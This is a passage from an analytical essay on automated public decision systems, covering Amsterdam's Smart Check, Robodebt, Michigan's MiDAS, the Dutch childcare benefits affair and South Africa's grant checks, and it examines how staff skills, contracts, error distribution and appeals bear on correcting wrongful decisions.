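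The list shows that institutions can stop using automated systems, but not how often they manage it, because Redden and her co-authors searched for cancelled systems, mostly in 2020, and had no count of the failing ones that stayed in use. They looked at why systems stopped rather than how well staff coped afterwards. Many of the 61 systems supported decisions that people still made. A police force that gives up facial recognition, for example, still has officers who can investigate as they did before. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically and stopped in 2019, is a better example of a government taking back something it had automated.

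### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ended Smart Check while it was still easy to do so. The system scored new welfare applications for signs of error or fraud, and investigators would then look into the ones it flagged. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age. Early tests still showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the team gave some of the training cases more weight until most of the gap disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications, while caseworkers screened applications as usual.

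The bias came back, but now the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that needed investigating. The city ended the project that November.

Amsterdam lost little beyond roughly half a million euros, because it had not dismissed anyone on account of the model and its caseworkers were still doing the job. The pilot also compared the model directly with the caseworkers, which showed the city that the model wasn't an improvement. A city that had replaced its caseworkers first could have found the same bias and had no staff to take the applications back.

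### Practising without the system

Airlines have the longest experience of keeping people ready to take over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Practice may matter most for the mental part of the job. When Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising when an instrument had failed. A caseworker's job is almost entirely mental, so benefits offices may struggle to keep staff able to take decisions back.

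van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule similar "AI-off" periods, in routine work or simulation, and to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The separate audits are a good idea whatever the truth about deskilling, because a hospital that measures only the combined result can't tell how its doctors would do alone.

It's less clear that AI-off periods would be enough. The Polish doctors already worked without the tool in 47% of their examinations after it arrived, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice. If their detection fell because using the tool had weakened their skill, then frequent practice didn't prevent it. If it fell because the patients had changed, the study is no reason to schedule practice. The Japanese hospital also left AI out of half its rooms, and unaided detection there didn't fall. Nobody has compared different amounts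 of practice, so a hospital that picks one day a month is guessing.

Practice can also disadvantage patients, because if a tool raises detection by four percentage points, those examined on AI-off days lose that benefit. In work that uses scans or files, an institution can avoid this by having a person decide first and running the software afterwards. The random sample of claims that caseworkers decide unaided, to detect drift, would also give them practice, but 1,030 claims a year shared among 17 caseworkers is only about 60 each. They could get more practice from closed files with known answers, where their mistakes would hurt nobody.

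### A permanent human caseload

An agency could go further and leave some of its claims to people permanently. If it chose 5% of its million claims at random, it would need about 11 caseworkers, costing £440,000 a year. Those 11 couldn't take over the whole caseload, but they could teach the people who would. Juniors would also have easy claims to learn on.

The agency would have to choose between rotating everyone through this work and giving it to a permanent team. Frigerio and colleagues find that a population is less likely to get stuck with AI when each person consistently works either with it or alone, because those who work alone stay highly skilled. That favours a permanent team, though it would divide the staff into experts and people who depend on the software. But if the software fails overnight, every caseworker may have to take over at once, and rotation would have prepared them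 for that. Airlines need all their pilots to practise for the same reason, since a few experts on the ground couldn't take over every plane.

Leaving 5% of claims to people also reduces accuracy. If the software is right on 97% of claims and caseworkers on 93%, leaving 50,000 claims a year to caseworkers produces 2,000 more errors. An agency could catch many of these by running the software after caseworkers decide and sending disagreements to a senior official. If it won't do this, it should at least tell claimants why some of them get a less accurate decision-maker.

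### Getting out of the contract

Much of the supplier problem is easier to solve before the agency signs a contract. The contract can require the supplier to return all records in a format other software can read, keep the previous version available, help with the handover and limit price rises. The agency can get these terms most easily while it still has its caseworkers and can refuse to sign.

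The notice period should match the time the agency needs to rebuild its staff. In the earlier example, caseworkers who were out of practice needed ten months to catch up with software that had become less accurate, and recruiting new caseworkers would take longer. Ninety days' notice would be far too short, especially if the supplier decides to leave. In three of the cases that Redden and colleagues found, the company withdrew the product.

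## Who bears the remaining errors, and whether they can contest them

Even an agency that can reverse a decision will have wronged some people before it does. Those who would automate wherever the machine is better mostly compare totals, so they prefer its 28,500 wrongful refusals per million claims to a caseworker's 47,500. Their critics want to know which people are wrongly refused.

A low average error rate is much easier to defend when it means occasional bad luck than when it shuts the same people out for good. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 3% of its 950,000 eligible claimants every year. If the errors fall at random, about 26 people will be wrongly refused three years running, but if the software fails on the same kind of record each time, all 28,500 will. Caseworkers have blind spots too, but someone refused by one may get a different one next year.

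Four public programmes show how such errors arise and what happens to the people who bear them.

### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings they reported with the tax office's yearly figures. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so where people supplied no other evidence, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26.

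Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while she was out of work. The scheme would demand A$5,850 from someone who owes nothing.

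Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to provide details (Royal Commission overview, reprinted on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023). Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. In 2016, a minister boasted of going from 20,000 interventions a year to 20,000 a week (CDOTrends, *The Robodebt Scandal*).

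The scheme began in 2015, and the government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

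According to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), the Royal Commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Better software wouldn't have helped, because the instruction to average income was itself the mistake. An auditor who checked only whether the program divided correctly would have found almost no errors. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), also found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

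Robodebt is poor evidence of how often an adequate system makes errors, but it shows why an agency should measure accuracy against what the law entitles people to rather than against the program's own rule.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off staff and brought in a $46 million system called MiDAS. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automation in government, explains that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically found against the person. An employer and a former employee might, for example, record different leaving dates without either of them lying.

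Between 2013 and 2015, the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. The state seized their tax refunds, took money from their wages and charged penalties of four times the sum it said they owed, plus interest. About 1,100 of those accused filed for bankruptcy. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, and in 2023 the state settled a class action for $20 million.

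The chapter gives MiDAS an error rate of 93%, but that is the share of fraud findings that turned out to be wrong in the first batch the agency rechecked, not the share of all claims. The agency's fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

Staff involvement may therefore have helped a good deal, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff still took part in almost 10,000 false findings, and a 44% error rate in fraud findings is unacceptable by any plausible standard, whether or not staff are involved.

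### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials took part throughout. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. A family that received €12,000 and couldn't prove it had paid the last €300 of its own share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

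From 2013, Dutch officials used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency of fraud. They refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

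A Dutch parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

The risk model was decision support on the ten-level ladder, with a person in every case. That didn't protect these parents, because the officials were applying the same harsh rule and had no reason to doubt the scores. A perfectly accurate model would have found more parents with small gaps in their paperwork, and the authority would have ruined them too. The model selected people for scrutiny, and that burden fell more heavily on people without Dutch citizenship. The affair is evidence against the view that a human decision is a safeguard in itself, but it doesn't show that full automation would have treated parents less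 harshly.

### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults who have less than R624 a month. Software compares applicants with government databases and checks with their banks how much money they received. If they received more than R624, it refuses the grant for that month.

The bank check doesn't show why money arrived. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), points out that a deposit might be a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. If a woman's brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine, she can lose her grant. The databases are also out of date, so somebody may still be listed as a student or a worker long after leaving the course or job.

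In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria held that this vetting was unconstitutional. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, accepted that such a large programme needs safeguards against fraud. But he ruled that "income" means regular money from work or investments, and that the government was using the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

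The applicants in the case cited a 2021 research estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35%) were wrongly rejected because of old employment data. That estimate predates the current rules, under which the bank check overrides the databases.

The government appealed. It argued that expanding the grant as the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant.

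This case is the closest to the problem of an adequate but imperfect system. With up-to-date records, the database check might make few mistakes, and an agency could argue about whether the remaining errors were tolerable. But the bank check would still refuse the woman with the R700, because its rule is wrong. Wrongful refusals kept the grant within its budget, just as false fraud findings brought Michigan money, so neither agency had a financial reason to look for mistakes.

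### Why appeals undercount errors

If nobody else looks for the errors, the people harmed by them have to find them. Many never appeal. Some don't know that software decided their case, so a legal right to ask for human intervention is of little use to them. Others don't know that a decision was made at all. In Michigan, the agency sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped using after their benefits ended.

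People who suspect a mistake may be unable to prove it. Under Robodebt, they needed payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers that had closed. In a chapter of *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), the welfare law scholar Terry Carney adds that the agency's debt calculations came as printouts designed for its own staff and full of acronyms. He contrasts this with a Swedish student benefit, where case officers explained how they had treated changes in income and let people correct wrong information immediately.

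Others give up trying to contest a decision. Some Australians who phoned about their debts spent eight hours on hold. In South Africa, people have to appeal online even if they can't easily get internet access.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 600 suspect a mistake, 300 of those can find the papers they need, and 100 of those see an appeal through. Even if 90 appeals succeed, the agency learns of only 9% of its errors. Those 90 people are also likely to be the ones with the best records and the most help, so the agency gets a misleading picture of whom it has wronged.

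The real numbers can be much lower. According to Carney, Australia's external tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, or one in 2,000.

### What a reversal rate can and can't show

Critics often make the opposite mistake and treat the share of *appeals* that succeed as the share of *decisions* that were wrong. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. Their complaint alleged an error rate of 90%, because patients had won about 90% of appeals. It also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. (UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.)

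Take 100,000 denials. If 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win, that makes 180 reversals out of 200 appeals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800. In general, if a share *a* of people appeal and a share *r* of them win, and we count every reversal as an error and every failed appeal as a correct denial, then

$$ar\ \le\ \text{share of denials that were wrong}\ \le\ ar+(1-a)$$

Here the true share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

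A larger set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans have instead of the government's insurance. The health research organisation KFF reported that these plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. By the same formula, between 9.6% and 97.9% of all the refusals were wrong.

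Doctors are more likely to appeal a refusal that looks plainly wrong, which raises the reversal rate. A plan may also reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the original decision was reasonable given the information the plan had.

Measuring the overall rate of wrong refusals requires checking refusals whether or not anyone appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report, which reviewed a random sample of refusals from June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but still far too many for patients who needed the treatment. The years differ, and both sets of figures mix decisions by software with decisions by people.

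A *low* reversal rate is no more reassuring, because it does not show that the original refusals were sound. At the South African appeal hearing, the grant applicants' lawyers said the authorities reject 99% of appeals, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. But the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the process repeated the same faulty checks, as allAfrica (2026) reports, so the woman whose brother sent her R700 would fail again for the same reason.

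### Errors that people make unseen

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that offices run by people also wrong claimants without anyone noticing. A caseworker who disbelieves an honest applicant leaves a file that looks much like any other. Nobody holds inquiries into 200 caseworkers who each make a different mistake, even if together they harm more people than one faulty program. Carney, a severe critic of Robodebt, credits earlier automation with preventing some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff.

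Errors in software can also be easier to find, because they repeat. If the same fault affects 300 people and each has a 1% chance of appealing successfully, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. That success is evidence that the other 299 decisions were wrong too, whereas a successful appeal against one caseworker's misjudgment may not be evidence about anyone else's case.

Automated errors can also be quicker to correct. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Australian government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through income averaging. This helped people who had never appealed as well as those who had. It would be very hard to do the same for everyone a sceptical caseworker had wrongly disbelieved.

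But an institution gets these advantages only if it acts on what it learns. Many tribunal decisions had struck down the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal corrected the debts it reviewed, while the department kept raising others the same way. Some of the people it pursued went without food, and some killed themselves. Repayment has also been slow. The government expects to pay the latest compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, seven years after it stopped relying on averages.

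### What a working appeal needs

People can't appeal effectively unless they know what they are appealing against. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments disclose their use of automated decisions, explain in plain language how the process works, give people a clear path to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. But a general explanation on a website isn't enough for an individual. The South African woman can't tell what to correct from "your income was too high", but she can from "we counted a deposit of R700 on 3 May as income".

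She must then be able to submit new evidence to somebody who can act on it. The South African government conceded in court that its appeals were too narrow in this respect. The reviewer must be able to look beyond the original data and change the result, and the agency's other systems must apply the new decision. barnoldlaw (2022) reprints evidence to an Australian Senate committee about a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery was supposed to stop during her appeal. This was noted on her record, but staff couldn't override the automated process.

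The Royal Commission would generally have the agency not recover a debt while somebody disputes it. People who do owe money can then delay paying by objecting. A short deadline for the agency to decide would limit the delay, and it seems fairer to make the agency wait than to take money from somebody who may not owe it. Suspending recovery doesn't help a new applicant who has never received anything, so she needs a quick decision or an emergency payment.

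People also need ways to appeal in person and by phone, and some will need a lawyer or adviser. The commission asked the government to consider the work of legal aid and community legal centres when it sets their funding. The agency could do part of the work of an appeal itself, for example by asking an employer for old pay records instead of making a former employee find them.

Hearing appeals takes a manageable number of staff. If software refuses 77,000 claims a year, a tenth of the claimants appeal and each appeal takes an hour, the agency needs about five caseworkers. If everybody appeals, it needs about 51. An agency that makes appeals easier should budget for more of them, and shouldn't treat the increase as a sign that its decisions have got worse.

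The results of successful appeals must also reach whoever controls the software. The commission recommended that officials identify significant tribunal rulings, report them to senior staff and publish important first decisions. When an agency finds a fault that could affect other people, it should go further and find and reopen every case with the same fault, without waiting for complaints.

Even a very good appeals system will miss people who never use it. The commission therefore also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It could investigate 400 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed. If 37% of them were wrong, the body would know the error rate among all unappealed refusals to within about five percentage points, and the people in the sample who had been wrongly refused would get their money.
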